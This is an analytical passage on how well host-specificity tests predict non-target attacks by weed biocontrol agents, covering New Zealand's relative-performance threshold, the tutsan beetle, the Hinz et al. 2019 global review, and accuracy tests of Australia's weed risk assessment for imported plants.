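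A threshold has a plausible biological basis. If an agent multiplies tenfold each generation on the weed, and other causes of death are the same on another plant, its numbers there should multiply by about ten times that plant's combined score. It can persist on that plant alone only if the result is at least one. An agent would therefore have to multiply at least twentyfold on the weed to persist on a plant that scores 0.05, but only about threefold to persist on one that scores 0.33. This suggests that the threshold should differ between agents, since a very fast-breeding insect might persist on a plant with a low score. Even a slow breeder could spill over from a large population on the weed.

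### Why choice tests gave no usable threshold

Agents attacked plants with egg-laying scores as low as 0.06 in choice tests. A cut-off below that would exclude nearly every agent that laid a noticeable number of eggs on a non-target plant. Choice-test scores had no significant relationship with whether sustained attack occurred.

The misleading low scores came from the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth, which both eat seeds. Seeds are available for only part of the year, so a seed-feeder can easily emerge when the weed has none. A choice test with both plants at the right stage cannot show what the insect does then. In the broom beetle's original test, tree lucerne effectively scored zero, so no cut-off would have flagged it.

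When Paynter left out the seed-feeders, the lowest score at which any attack occurred rose to 0.57. There is a good biological reason to leave them out, but Paynter did so after seeing which agents had caused the problem. Leaf-feeders can also be left without a choice if they destroy most of the weed. Choice tests may therefore work better for leaf-feeders but still not be fully reliable.

### How few cases support the threshold

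Thirty-eight pairs is a small sample for a national rule, and the pairs are not independent, because some agents appear more than once. By 2010 New Zealand had released 49 weed agents, but fewer than half had the right combination of test results and field surveys. Paynter also warns that the original data were sometimes of questionable quality, and that the thresholds for sustained attack are based on few examples.

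Even if all 38 pairs had scored below the threshold of 0.33 and none had led to an attack, the true attack rate for such pairs could still be as high as 7.6%, with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for the safflower plants. Fewer pairs actually scored below the threshold, so the uncertainty is greater. The threshold is the lowest score among pairs that led to an attack so far, so new cases can only lower it.

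The records contained no serious attack on a native plant or a crop. Most of the attacked plants were introduced relatives of the weeds. The threshold therefore predicts whether an agent will use a plant at all, and there is little evidence on whether it predicts serious damage to a native species. The threshold is probably stricter than the Act in this respect, because the Act bars significant displacement but allows minor feeding.

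A better test would apply the threshold to agents that were not used to set it. The United States, Australia and South Africa have each released many more agents than New Zealand, but researchers would first have to survey the non-target plants there properly. Otherwise they might count a plant as safe only because nobody had checked it for damage.

### The North American comparison

Grevstad and colleagues (2021) examined the same question with North American data and found no cut-off that removed the risk without also rejecting safe agents. Landcare Research describes this work as support for using relative performance, with that important qualification.

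Their error trade-off curve shows how false negatives and false positives change as the cut-off moves. As an invented example, suppose researchers have scored ten plants. Agents later attack five of them, which scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. They leave alone the other five, which scored 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A regulator refuses an agent if the plant scores above the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Attacked plants wrongly cleared | Safe plants wrongly flagged |
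|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.35 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.55 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Plotting one error against the other for every possible cut-off gives the curve. With a perfect test, some cut-off would make both errors zero. No cut-off does that here, because a plant that scored 0.2 was attacked and plants that scored 0.3 and 0.5 were not. Changing the cut-off only selects a different point on the same curve. To reduce both errors at once, researchers need a more informative test, such as one that measures the insect's response to a plant's scent.

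This contradicts the New Zealand result less than it might seem to. Paynter and colleagues found a score below which no attack had occurred, so their threshold gave no false negatives among the 38 pairs, but they did not find that every plant above it was attacked. With more agents, the lowest score at which an attack occurred would probably fall, and a cautious regulator would have to refuse more safe agents to stay below it.

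The choice of cut-off depends on how bad each error would be. A regulator who thinks a harmful release is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal should choose a lower cut-off than one who thinks the two are equally bad. New Zealand's Act allows the EPA to make this comparison for each weed and agent. A regulator that may consider only the risk will tend to choose the lowest cut-off, even when the weed is doing severe damage.

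### The tutsan beetle

The tutsan leaf beetle, *Chrysolina abchasica*, comes from Georgia in the Caucasus and had never been used for biological control anywhere. Tutsan belongs to the genus *Hypericum*, which has four native species in New Zealand. Researchers could not import the native species into Georgia and grow them for a field test, so the application relied on laboratory scores.

Landcare Research's *Evaluation of the host range of Lathronympha strigana* covers the beetle and a moth proposed alongside it. The researchers tested three of the four native *Hypericum* species and used a close relative in place of the fourth, which they could not obtain. The beetle laid no eggs on one of the three, and its larvae died there. It completed its development on the other two, so it would have failed a rule that barred any agent able to live on a native plant.

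| Plant | Egg-laying score | Survival score, first and second tests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutsan (target) | 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| St John's wort (weed) | 0.35 | 0.47 and 0.61 | 0.17–0.21 |
| *Hypericum pusillum* (native) | 0.22 | 0.05 and 0.26 | 0.01–0.06 |
| *Hypericum rubicundulum* (native) | 0.17 | 0.05 and 0.34 | 0.01–0.06 |

The egg-laying scores came from a choice test, so Landcare Research compared them with separate thresholds from Paynter and colleagues, 0.307 for any attack and 0.56 for sustained attack. The native plants scored far below both. Many of the adults reared on these plants also died soon after emerging, which the survival scores do not reflect.

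The weak point is that the beetles had tutsan available when they laid their eggs. If they make tutsan scarce, they may lay more eggs on native plants, as the thistle weevil did. In the worst case they would lay as many on *H. rubicundulum* as on tutsan. The egg-laying score would then be 1, and the combined score would equal the survival score of 0.34, right at the no-choice threshold. This is unlikely, but an egg-laying test without tutsan, like the one the researchers ran for the moth, would have been a useful check.

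The two St John's wort beetles already in New Zealand, close relatives of the tutsan beetle with similar habits, offer some reassurance. Their combined scores on native *Hypericum* ranged from 0.307 to 1.135, so one beetle scored higher on a native plant than on the weed, yet Landcare Research describes the beetles' effects on the native plants as trivial. A regulator who treated the threshold as an automatic bar would have refused both, including the one whose score of 0.307 appears to have set it.

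The EPA approved the tutsan beetle in 2016, and the first releases followed in 2017. Landcare Research's *Tutsan beetle* reports that it has established at only one or two sites and that its effect on tutsan is still unknown. Horizons Regional Council's *Weeding out Tutsan* reports that it has yet to build up large numbers near Taumarunui, where it was released. Landcare Research considers the beetle's development on native plants "just a laboratory artefact" and gives no results from field surveys of those plants. Landcare Research may well be right, but the beetle is still too scarce to provide much of a test. The prediction will be worth checking if the beetle becomes common, especially if tutsan then declines.

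### How many larvae to test

All these scores depend on how many insects the researchers test. In a 2013 study, Withers and colleagues considered whether the buddleia leaf weevil might attack a native hebe. They calculated that if only 2% of larvae could survive on the hebe, researchers would need about 300 replicates for an 80% chance of detecting any survivors. New Zealand researchers typically used about a tenth as many.

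That figure seems to assume a demanding definition of detection. If each larva has a 2% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of n larvae survives is

1 − 0.98^n

The chance of at least one survivor reaches 80% with about 80 larvae. With 300 larvae it is 99.8%, and the chance of four or more survivors is 85%. Withers and colleagues presumably wanted enough survivors for a statistical test, but a regulator who only wants to know whether the plant is a possible host needs just one.

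The threshold makes the requirement look even easier to meet. If 80% of larvae survive on the weed, a survival score of 0.34 corresponds to about 27% survival on the test plant. A test with 25 larvae, the number used per plant in the first tutsan beetle test, would produce at least one survivor more than 99.9% of the time. But this is reassuring only if the threshold is right and 2% survival is harmless.

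A regulator who uses the threshold also needs to know whether survival is above or below 27%, but a test of 25 larvae gives only a rough estimate. If true survival were 27%, such a test would typically give a result between about 10% and 45%, or a score between 0.12 and 0.56. Measuring survival to within five percentage points would take about 300 larvae, the number Withers and colleagues proposed for a different purpose.

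The tutsan results show how much this can matter. In the first test, one of 25 larvae (4%) survived on each of the two native hosts. In the second, which followed larvae from eggs laid on the plants, survival was 23% on one host and 31% on the other. The researchers suspected that they had missed some eggs, which would have made survival look too high. The first test also had problems. Its larvae had already fed on tutsan for up to a week, and they shared plants in groups of five, so they were not 25 independent trials.

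## The global audit of weed-control agents

New Zealand's threshold is based on 38 agent-plant pairs from a single country. Measuring how often predictions fail worldwide requires checking what the agent did after every recorded release. The fullest attempt is the 2019 review by Hinz and colleagues, *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* It found that 60 of 457 agents (13.1%) had attacked non-target plants in the field, and that less than 1% of releases had been wrongly predicted to be safe. The first figure is probably too low, and the second uses an unhelpful denominator.

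### How the reviewers counted

The three reviewers started from a world catalogue of weed agents that they had helped edit. They added cases from ten earlier reviews, as well as theses, unpublished reports and messages from other researchers. They counted a release separately if the country, the source of the insects or the target weed was new, and arrived at 1,517 releases between 1863 and 2008.

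The catalogue ran to the end of 2012, but the reviewers stopped at 2008 because they knew of no attack from a later release and thought too little time had passed for one to come to light. *Biological control of weeds* (Schwarzländer, Hinz and colleagues, 2018) counts 1,555 releases of 468 agents up to 2012, so the cut-off removed only 38 releases and 11 agents.

An attack counted if it happened in the open on a native plant or a useful one, such as a crop or an ornamental. Feeding in laboratories and experimental plots did not count, nor did attacks confined to invasive relatives of the weed. Brief feeding counted even if the plant recovered, so 13.1% is not the share of agents that did lasting harm.

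Besides spillover and sustained attack, the reviewers used a third category, collateral damage, in which a very large population of agents strips the weed and then feeds on unrelated plants nearby. Loosestrife beetles did this to roses in residential parts of Oregon. The agents cannot develop on these plants, so the damage stops within days or a couple of weeks.

The count has errors in both directions. If an agent released against four weeds in one country attacked another plant, the reviewers usually could not tell which release was responsible, so they counted all four. They also included three agents that had not been proven responsible. But they probably missed unrecorded attacks by generalist insects released long ago. They counted separately 14 agents that attacked non-target plants in countries they had reached by accident or on their own. Six of these had not attacked non-target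 plants in the country where they were originally released, so including them could raise the total from 60 agents to as many as 66.

### The decline between periods

| Measure | Released until 1960 | Released 1991–2008 | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that attacked non-target plants | 18.2% | 9.9% | 0.061 |
| Releases that led to an attack | 14.8% | 5.3% | < 0.001 |
| Agents that caused sustained attack | 12% | 1% | 0.021 |

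P is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the true rate had never changed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, so the decline for agents, with a published P of 0.061, narrowly misses that standard. The evidence may be weaker, because Hinz and colleagues report a test statistic of 3.51 with two degrees of freedom, the usual number for comparing three periods, and this gives P = e^(−3.51/2), or 0.17. The published value fits one degree of freedom, which would test for a steady trend.

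The decline for releases looks much more certain, but the releases are not independent, because several countries often release the same agent. One insect with a narrow diet can therefore add many safe releases to the total. The reviewers mention that programmes in Africa and Oceania reused agents that had already proved safe elsewhere. If such repeats became more common, the rate per release would fall even without better tests of new agents.

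The fall in sustained attack is the most persuasive of the three. Sustained attack is the most damaging kind of non-target attack, and all 18 agents responsible for it were first released before 1996. Only two, New Zealand's gorse pod moth and a sap-sucking treehopper released in Australia, came from the last period.

All these percentages include agents that never established and therefore could not attack anything for long. The reviewers had abundance data for 652 releases, which presumably exclude most of the failures. Of these, 85 (13%) led to an attack, compared with 8% of all releases. Attack was about as common where the agent was abundant (46 of 336 releases) as where it was less abundant (39 of 316). Hinz and colleagues conclude that researchers can predict an agent's host range even if its population later grows very large. That seems reasonable for whether an agent attacks a plant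 at all, but the comparison does not cover how much damage the agent does.

### Most surprises involved untested plants

Some releases led to more than one kind of attack, so the reviewers split the record into 132 cases.

| Evidence before release | Cases |
|---|---|
| Attack was predictable | 49 |
| Attack was predictable, but not its extent | 21 |
| Attack was not predicted, and nobody had tested the plant | 58 |
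| Attack was not predicted, although researchers had tested the plant | 4 |

In 58 of the 62 unpredicted cases (94%), researchers were surprised because they had not tested the plant, rather than because a test had given the wrong answer.

In 1995, researchers in Australia released a treehopper against lantana, an invasive shrub. It spread to fiddlewood, a popular ornamental tree that they had not tested. Later surveys in Mexico, where the insect is native, also found it on fiddlewood, at low density. Hinz and colleagues think the researchers would probably have put fiddlewood on the test list if they had done those surveys first.

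Test lists seem to have improved. Untested plants accounted for 54% of the cases from agents released between 1961 and 1990, but 16% of those from 1991 to 2008. Over the same periods, the share of predicted cases rose from 33% to 70%. Three-quarters of all cases involved plants in the weed's family, which supports Wapshere's advice to test close relatives first. Most of the exceptions were collateral damage, and the rest came from five insects with broad diets that were released against lantana between 1902 and 1960 with little or no testing.

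Hinz and colleagues conclude that choosing better test plants could have avoided more than 90% of the unpredicted attacks. This is too optimistic, because 19 of the 132 cases were collateral damage to unrelated plants, and most of those were unpredicted attacks on untested species. For example, nobody choosing relatives of purple loosestrife would have thought to test roses. Excluding collateral damage, better lists could have caught between 39 and 48 of the 62 unpredicted attacks, or 63 to 77%. The claim also holds only if the extra tests would have given the right answer and regulators would have acted on it. In the other 70 cases, there was already enough information to expect an attack, and the releases went ahead.

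### "Predictable" in hindsight

The reviewers called an attack predictable if the information available before release gave reason to expect it. They judged this afterwards, knowing what the agent had done. Nineteen of the 21 cases in which the extent of attack was underestimated involved three weevils released against thistles in North America. One was *Larinus*, which tests had suggested was unlikely to attack native thistles. The reviewers still treated its attacks as predictable because European records showed that it used several genera of thistles.

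That is a fair reading of the old evidence, but the people who decided to release the weevil did not read it that way. Judged by what researchers actually forecast, some of these cases would be false negatives, including some of the worst damage to native plants. A fairer test of predictability would be to mix the original reports with reports on agents that never attacked non-target plants, give them all to reviewers who do not know the outcomes, and see which agents they flag.

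The reviewers' ties to the field matter most for judgements like this. Hinz works for CABI, which carries out biological control projects and partly funded the review. Schwarzländer studies weed agents at the University of Idaho, and Winston is a consultant and the catalogue's lead editor. In 2014 Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues had already argued that US regulators were refusing too many safe agents. These ties don't make the counts wrong, and including the three doubtful agents went against the reviewers' interest. The reviewers published a list of their cases, so critics can reclassify them.

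### The four false negatives

In four cases, an agent attacked a plant that researchers had tested and judged safe. Two of the cases involved the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth in New Zealand. The others were in India and South Africa.

India released a leaf beetle against parthenium, an invasive weed. In tests before release, the beetle did not nibble the sunflower varieties researchers offered it, and its larvae cannot develop on sunflower. But in the field, adults fed on young sunflower leaves. Researchers found that wind had carried parthenium pollen onto the leaves and that the pollen stimulated the beetles to feed. The feeding declined as parthenium became scarcer, and crop yields did not suffer. Tests on sunflower plants without parthenium pollen could not have revealed this feeding, however many beetles the researchers used.

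South Africa released a gall wasp in 1982 against an invasive acacia. The wasp lays its eggs in buds, which then swell into galls instead of growing normally. In choice tests, females tried to lay eggs on blackwood, a related tree with commercial uses, but no galls formed. When the wasp later became exceptionally abundant, it did form underdeveloped galls on blackwood. The attack was brief, and there have been no recent reports of it. It is unclear whether the tests failed to predict the attack because researchers ran only choice tests or because the wasp attacks blackwood only during outbreaks.

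None of the four agents did significant harm to the plants that researchers had wrongly cleared. Hinz and colleagues recommend no-choice tests, because the wasp and the broom seed beetle were both originally screened with choice tests. For especially important plants, they also suggest checking whether females can mature eggs after feeding on them. If the females cannot, any attack is likely to be spillover.

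### What should the four cases be divided by?

| Denominator | False negatives as a share |
|---|---|
| All 1,517 releases | 0.3% |
| All 457 agents | 0.9% |
| All 132 cases of attack | 3.0% |
| The 62 unpredicted cases | 6.5% |

The "less than 1%" in the 2019 review is a share of releases. The abstract of a follow-up, *A global review of target impact and direct nontarget effects* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2020), applies the same figure to cases of attack, but that share is 3% in the 2019 data.

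Releases are a poor denominator for the false-negative rate because a release may follow tests on 60 plants or no tests at all. An untested release involves no prediction, so it cannot produce a false negative, but counting it makes the rate look lower. Many releases before 1960 were untested.

A regulator who sees that a plant passed its tests wants to know how likely the agent is to attack it anyway:

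cleared plants that the agent attacked ÷ all cleared plants

Even a rate per cleared pair of agent and plant can mislead if most of the cleared plants were never at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers clear 900 pairs and four later lead to attacks, a rate of 0.4%. If only 100 of the pairs involve close relatives of the weed, and all four attacks are among them, the rate for close relatives is 4%. If surveyors have checked only 25 of those 100 pairs in the field, the rate among checked pairs is 16%. The most useful denominator would therefore be the number of cleared relatives of the weed that grow within the agent's reach and that surveyors have checked for damage.

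No worldwide dataset of this kind seems to exist. Suckling and Sforza note in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (2014) that researchers rarely publish their laboratory host tests and few countries survey non-target plants systematically. The 38 New Zealand pairs combine tests with surveys but leave out the plants that passed a no-choice test, which are the ones needed here.

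The 2019 review does allow a rough estimate of a different rate, the share of attacked plants that earlier evidence had wrongly cleared. Researchers had grounds for a prediction in 74 cases, the 70 predictable ones and the four false negatives. They wrongly predicted no attack in four of these, or 5%. Counting underestimates of an attack's extent as errors raises the total to 25, or 34%. Both figures probably make screening look worse than it is, because they leave out dangerous agents that regulators correctly refused.

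### What New Zealand's surveys add

By 2008 New Zealand had released 50 of the 457 agents, and eight of them (16%) had attacked non-target plants. Among the 33 agents that researchers had systematically surveyed, the rate was 24%. The 16% rate is lower because it counts unexamined agents as safe.

The country's first systematic survey, *Safety in New Zealand weed biocontrol*, covered 20 agents, and 16 of them appeared to attack only their targets. Two others, a moth and a leaf-mining fly, fed on native plants. The damage was very minor, and tests had predicted it. The remaining two were the broom seed beetle and the gorse pod moth. Matthews, Fraser and de Lange (2023), in *Biological control of weeds in Aotearoa / New Zealand*, counted eight cases of non-target attack, all minor.

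If 24% of agents worldwide had attacked non-target plants, the total would be about 111 rather than 60. But New Zealand's 24% is based on only 33 agents, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 42%, which includes the world average of 13%.

Some false negatives outside New Zealand probably went unnoticed. Two of the 33 agents surveyed in New Zealand (6%) had attacked a plant that researchers had wrongly cleared, compared with 0.9% of agents worldwide. New Zealand released about a ninth of the world's agents but accounts for two of the four known false negatives. If every agent were equally likely to produce a detected false negative, New Zealand would have at least two of the four only about 6% of the time.

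### Other explanations for the decline

Stricter testing is only one possible reason for the fall in attacks. Another is that recent agents have had less time to be caught. The broom seed beetle was released in 1987, and nobody found it on tree lucerne until 1999. Suppose the share of attacks discovered after t years is

1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the time it takes to discover half of them. The average agent from 1991–2008 had been in the field for about 18 years by the time of the review. If m is 12 years, people would have found about two-thirds of the attacks from these agents. A true rate of 18.2%, unchanged since before 1960, would then have looked like 12%. To explain the whole fall to 9.9%, m would have to be about 16 years.

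Delay could therefore explain much of the decline in the rate for agents, though the formula is rough and assumes that people have found every attack by the oldest agents. Delay is a less convincing explanation for the fall in sustained attack from 12% to 1%. A better analysis would compare agents at the same age, for example by counting only attacks found within ten years of release.

Uneven monitoring could bias the trend either way. Scientists have paid more attention to non-target damage since the 1990s, so they may have watched recent agents more closely than early ones, which would make the true decline larger than it looks. But the reviewers also suggest that low rates in Africa and Oceania may partly reflect weak monitoring. If those regions' share of releases grew, the recorded worldwide rate would fall even if the true rate did not.

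Programmes may also have chosen safer targets, meaning weeds with few close native relatives. The reviewers suggest a lack of such relatives as one reason for Australia's low rate. Of the Australian releases that led to attacks, 48% affected native plants, compared with 87% in North America. But New Zealand and Hawaii also have distinctive native plants, and their rates are not as low. The reviewers did not compare how many native relatives the target weeds had in each period, so the effect on the trend is unknown. Choosing safer targets improves practice, but it does not make the tests more accurate.

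The tests probably got better, since researchers now examine more of the plants that agents later attack. It is uncertain how much of the decline this explains.

### Earlier reviews

The case for choosing targets carefully comes largely from *Predictable risk to native plants in weed biological control* (Pemberton, 2000), which examined 117 agents established in Hawaii, the continental United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen of them, all insects, together used 41 native plant species. Of these plants, 36 belonged to the same genus as a target weed and four to closely related genera. Only one agent used an unrelated native plant. Pemberton recommended choosing weeds with few or no native relatives in their genus, and agents with narrow diets.

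Hinz and colleagues repeated this analysis for the same regions, using releases up to 2008. They found that 20 of 211 agents (9.5%) had attacked native plants, compared with Pemberton's 15 of 117 (12.8%), and took the drop as a sign of better testing. But Pemberton counted only established agents, while Hinz and colleagues counted every agent released. In New Zealand, about 36% of weed agents failed to establish. If the same share failed in these regions, the newer figure would be 20 of about 135 established agents, or 15%, and the apparent improvement would disappear.

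Suckling and Sforza asked how serious the damage was. They graded it on a five-step scale:

- **Minimal:** occasional feeding, with little successful development.
- **Minor:** damage to individual plants, which recover.
- **Moderate:** a self-sustaining population of the agent that reduces the plant population's reproduction.
- **Major:** an easily detected effect on the plant population.
- **Massive:** a rapid decline or the loss of the species.

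Suckling and Sforza found that 43 of 512 agents (8.4%) had attacked non-target plants. The most serious impact was graded minimal for 33 of these agents and minor for six. For the other four (0.8% of all agents), it was graded moderate or worse: the cactus moth, *Rhinocyllus*, *Larinus* and a third thistle weevil. Suckling and Sforza describe this as a safety record of more than 99%.

Their total is lower than the 60 agents in the later review partly because they left out cases they considered negligible, such as the parthenium beetle's feeding on sunflower. Their 0.8% covers damage to plant populations whether or not anyone had predicted it, so it is a different measure from the "less than 1%" for false negatives.

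Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2019) reviewed the same literature in *Risks and Rewards* and found the conclusion that harm is rare and minimal "overstated". Most studies had too little data or were not designed to measure effects on non-target plants. Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports that fewer than 3% of more than 425 papers had a design good enough to detect a decline in the weed and also found a measurable effect. That figure is about whether the agents work, so it does not show how many studies adequately measured non-target harm.

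Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes lack follow-up studies, but they think people would probably have noticed a plant population in decline. Hinz and colleagues say much the same about rare plants in the countries most active in weed control. This is plausible for a conspicuous plant or a crop, but less convincing for an obscure native plant without earlier records like those ecologists had for Platte thistle. The known cases of serious harm are therefore better read as a minimum, though it would be surprising if there were many more as severe as that of the cactus moth.

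Fungi have a particularly clean record. Barton (2004), in *How good are we at predicting the field host-range of fungal pathogens*, reviewed 26 species released since 1971 and found no reports of unexpected attacks on non-target plants. Several had infected plants in tests that they never infected in the field. But with only 26 species, the true rate of unexpected attack could still be as high as 11%, with 95% confidence. Insects have produced about one known false negative per hundred agents, so a sample of 26 insects would probably have had a clean record too.

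An undated leaflet in Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* gives only eight reports worldwide of insects attacking plants that safety tests had not predicted they would attack. The 2019 review lists 62 unpredicted cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one insect can account for several cases, but the large gap suggests that the earlier count missed many attacks.

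### Releases since 2008

The latest worldwide figure appears to come from the 2020 follow-up. Undark reports that nearly 20% of agents released before 1960 had attacked the wrong species, compared with about 5% of those released between 2009 and 2016. Hinz told the magazine that these figures include agents "just nibbling on a plant".

The 5% is encouraging but very uncertain. The catalogue gained 11 new agents between 2009 and 2012. At that pace there would have been about 22 by 2016, and 5% of 22 is about one agent. With one attack among 22 agents, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 23%. The newest agents had also been in the field for only about four years. A year earlier, the reviewers had not known of any attack by an agent released after 2008, so the figure had risen from zero within a year.

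Researchers can now start a fuller audit with iBiocontrol's *Biological Control of Weeds*, the online version of the catalogue, which covers releases up to the end of 2020. It records whether each agent established, how abundant it became and how much it affected the weed. Its standard entries do not cover attacks on other plants, so researchers would have to collect those records separately, and in most countries they would have to do the surveys first. Kayri Havens, the critical review's lead author, told Undark that understanding a project's ecological effects takes years or even decades of monitoring, and that US science budgets are being cut.

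## Australia's weed risk assessment for imported plants

Australia's weed risk assessment screens plants proposed for import, such as garden flowers and pasture grasses. It does not cover biological control agents. It dates from the same period as the reforms of host-range testing. Researchers in many countries have measured how often it wrongly accepts or rejects a plant.

Wrong refusals are easier to detect for plants than for biological control agents, because many foreign plants arrived before anyone screened them. Researchers can fill in the questionnaire for such a plant as if it were newly proposed, then compare the result with how the plant has behaved.

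### From a prohibited list to a permitted list

People deliberately introduced 67% of Australia's naturalised plants (foreign species that now reproduce in the wild) as ornamentals or for agriculture, according to *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale 2010).

Before 1996, officials checked proposed imports against a list of prohibited species. The list covered plants that were known weeds elsewhere or carried known pests and diseases, so it offered little protection against plants with no such history. In 1996, government reviewers concluded that the list did too little to keep out new weeds, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system*. They recommended a list of permitted plants instead.

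The government adopted the weed risk assessment in April 1997. Soon afterwards, it barred imports of every plant species not on the new permitted list. To add a species, an importer needed an assessment showing that it was unlikely to become a weed. New Zealand adopted the system at about the same time, with few changes.

The permitted list originally included 2,913 whole genera, which presumably let in some species that nobody had assessed. In 2006 the department finished replacing each genus with the species in it that were already in Australia.

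### Forty-nine questions and a score

Paul Pheloung developed the questionnaire at Western Australia's agriculture department. It has up to 49 questions about the plant's origin and behaviour elsewhere, its undesirable traits, and its biology. On a typical question, "yes" adds a point, "no" subtracts one and "unknown" scores zero. Some questions carry more weight, and a record as a weed elsewhere counts for more if the plant also suits the local climate.

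The Australian Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* gives three outcomes:

| Total score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Accept |
| 1 to 6 | Reject for now, pending further evaluation |
| Above 6 | Reject |

An assessor needs only ten answers to produce a score: two on origin and history, two on undesirable traits and six on biology. Allowing for gaps lets assessors score more species. The department says it also increases the system's "predictive power" for little-known species, but it is hard to see how missing information makes a prediction better. An unknown answer usually scores zero, so a plant could stay below 1 partly because nobody has studied it. However, if detailed climate information is missing, assessors assume that the plant suits the climate well, which counts against the plant.

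#### Scoring miconia

*Miconia calvescens*, a tree from the mountain forests of tropical America, grows up to 15 metres tall. People introduced it to Hawaii in 1961, and by 1997 it was on four of the islands. *Status, ecology, and management of the invasive plant, Miconia calvescens* (1997) calls it potentially the most damaging weed of Pacific island rainforests.

Miconia scores 14 on Hawaii's version of the questionnaire. The University of Hawaii lists eight of the plant's risk factors. The table gives seven of them the standard one point each, and the last row before the total contains the remaining points.

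| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Grows from sea level to 6,000 feet | 1 |
| Tolerates shade | 1 |
| Regrows after damage | 1 |
| Can fertilise itself | 1 |
| Produces more than 1,000 seeds per square metre | 1 |
| Birds spread its seeds | 1 |
| People easily spread it by accident | 1 |
| Environmental weed in Tahiti, plus all other answers | 7 |
| **Total** | **14** |

The seven traits alone bring the score to 7, just enough for rejection. But a few answers that subtract points could have moved miconia into the middle band, and an assessor in 1961 might not have known about its behaviour in Tahiti. The score of 14 therefore doesn't prove that the questionnaire would have kept miconia out of Hawaii.

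### The first eight years

*An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation* (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009) reviewed Australia's early assessments of proposed imports and of species held in the country's plant collections. Assessors were most likely to reject grasses and members of the goosefoot family, and most likely to accept palms and members of a family of mostly tropical trees and shrubs.

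Australia rejected fewer than 30% of new species outright and accepted the rest or held them for further evaluation, according to *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* (Gordon 2008). Nurseries and farmers could therefore still import many new plants, though not those awaiting further evaluation.

Weber and colleagues also found that much of the questionnaire made little difference to the outcome. A model using only five variables gave the same result as the full assessment for 71% of species. The five were:

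- whether people spread the plant by accident
- whether a species in the same genus is a weed
- whether the plant itself is a weed elsewhere
- whether it tolerates or benefits from cutting, cultivation or fire
- whether it can reproduce without seeds

This suggests a much shorter questionnaire might work nearly as well. But the model predicted the assessors' decisions, not which plants would become weeds. Where the two versions disagreed, the longer one may have been right more often.

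### How accurate is the score?

Gordon averaged results from tests on islands and continents, in temperate and tropical climates, and found that the system rejected 90% of major invaders and accepted 70% of non-invaders. The system is less reliable for plants that cause minor problems. In Pheloung's original calibration, it accepted 16% of the minor weeds but none of the serious ones.

In these tests, 27% of species fell in the middle band. Hawaii gives such plants a secondary screen, which rates them as high risk, low risk or still undecided. Gordon reports that secondary screening reduced the undecided share to 10%. Alligator pepper, for example, scored 5, which in Australia would mean further evaluation, but the Hawaii-Pacific Weed Risk Assessment Project rates it as low risk.

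Gordon's team also scored 100 plants that had entered the United States since 1995, to see how the system would affect importers. The system would have accepted more than 70, held 20 for further evaluation and rejected fewer than ten. The plants had arrived too recently to show whether they would become invasive, so the exercise measured how strict the system was rather than how accurate.

#### How researchers chose the test species

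Lonsdale suspects that the high accuracy figures partly reflect weak tests. Developers often design a screen using one group of species, then evaluate it on part of the same group. Pheloung calibrated the Australian system on 370 species, 286 of them weeds. The accept and reject thresholds came from those species, so good results on them are partly a product of the calibration. Later tests abroad are more independent, although many of the same weeds grow worldwide.

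Assessors also often know in advance whether a plant is a weed. In the original calibration, scientists scored species they knew and were told to treat them as if they had not yet reached Australia, which is hard to do with a notorious weed. Lonsdale recommends having one group decide which plants are weeds and a separate group score them, as medical researchers do.

Another problem is that assessors who use data from a country a weed has invaded, where it has escaped its natural enemies, may score it higher than they would have before anyone exported it. Some evaluations also dropped species with too little information, although these may be the hardest to judge.

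*Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* (Onderdonk, Gordon and colleagues, 2010) found that tests of the system differed in their proportions of weeds and in the evidence they required for an answer. When the researchers varied such details using data from Florida, overall accuracy changed relatively little. This is reassuring about the inconsistent methods, but it does not address a bias that all the tests share.

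The system may be more accurate than it appears, because some plants take centuries to become invasive, and a few of the "non-invaders" it rejected may yet become weeds.

#### Plants with no record elsewhere

A screen is most useful if it can identify weeds that have not yet invaded anywhere. *How robust is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment protocol?* (2012) tested this with 115 pine species in New Zealand and Great Britain. The scores helped predict which introduced pines would naturalise, but only if assessors knew whether the species had naturalised elsewhere. Even with that information, the scores did not predict how far a naturalised pine would spread, which matters more for the damage it does.

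Pines are a difficult case because species in one genus share so many traits, and the questionnaire might do better at separating less closely related plants. In Weber and colleagues' five-variable model, a record as a weed elsewhere was not the first variable that separated accepted plants from rejected ones. They take this as a sign that the system can catch species with no such record. But it shows only that such a plant can get a high score, and the pine study is better evidence on whether that score would be right.

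#### A recent test in Chile

In *Weed risk assessment validation*, Fuentes and Saldaña (2022) adapted the questionnaire for Chile and scored 369 foreign species that had already naturalised there. They ignored each plant's behaviour in Chile, since it would have revealed the outcome the questionnaire was meant to predict. The system rejected 339 species, held 28 for further evaluation and accepted only two.

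The researchers compared the scores of 110 species with seven specialists' opinions on which were invasive. A randomly chosen invader had a 96% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-invader. The scores therefore ranked plants very well, but this does not show that the cut-off is in the right place. The 369 species included 71 that an earlier Chilean classification had not confirmed as invasive. The system rejected all but 30 species in the whole study, so it must have rejected at least 41 of those 71.

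The cut-off seems too strict for Chile, at least for plants that have already naturalised, even after the researchers relaxed the scoring by removing the default points for climate. With those points included, the system rejected every species, including useful crops. A higher cut-off would let in more harmless plants but also more weeds. Regulators face the same trade-off with host-test scores.

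### Why most of the plants stopped may be harmless

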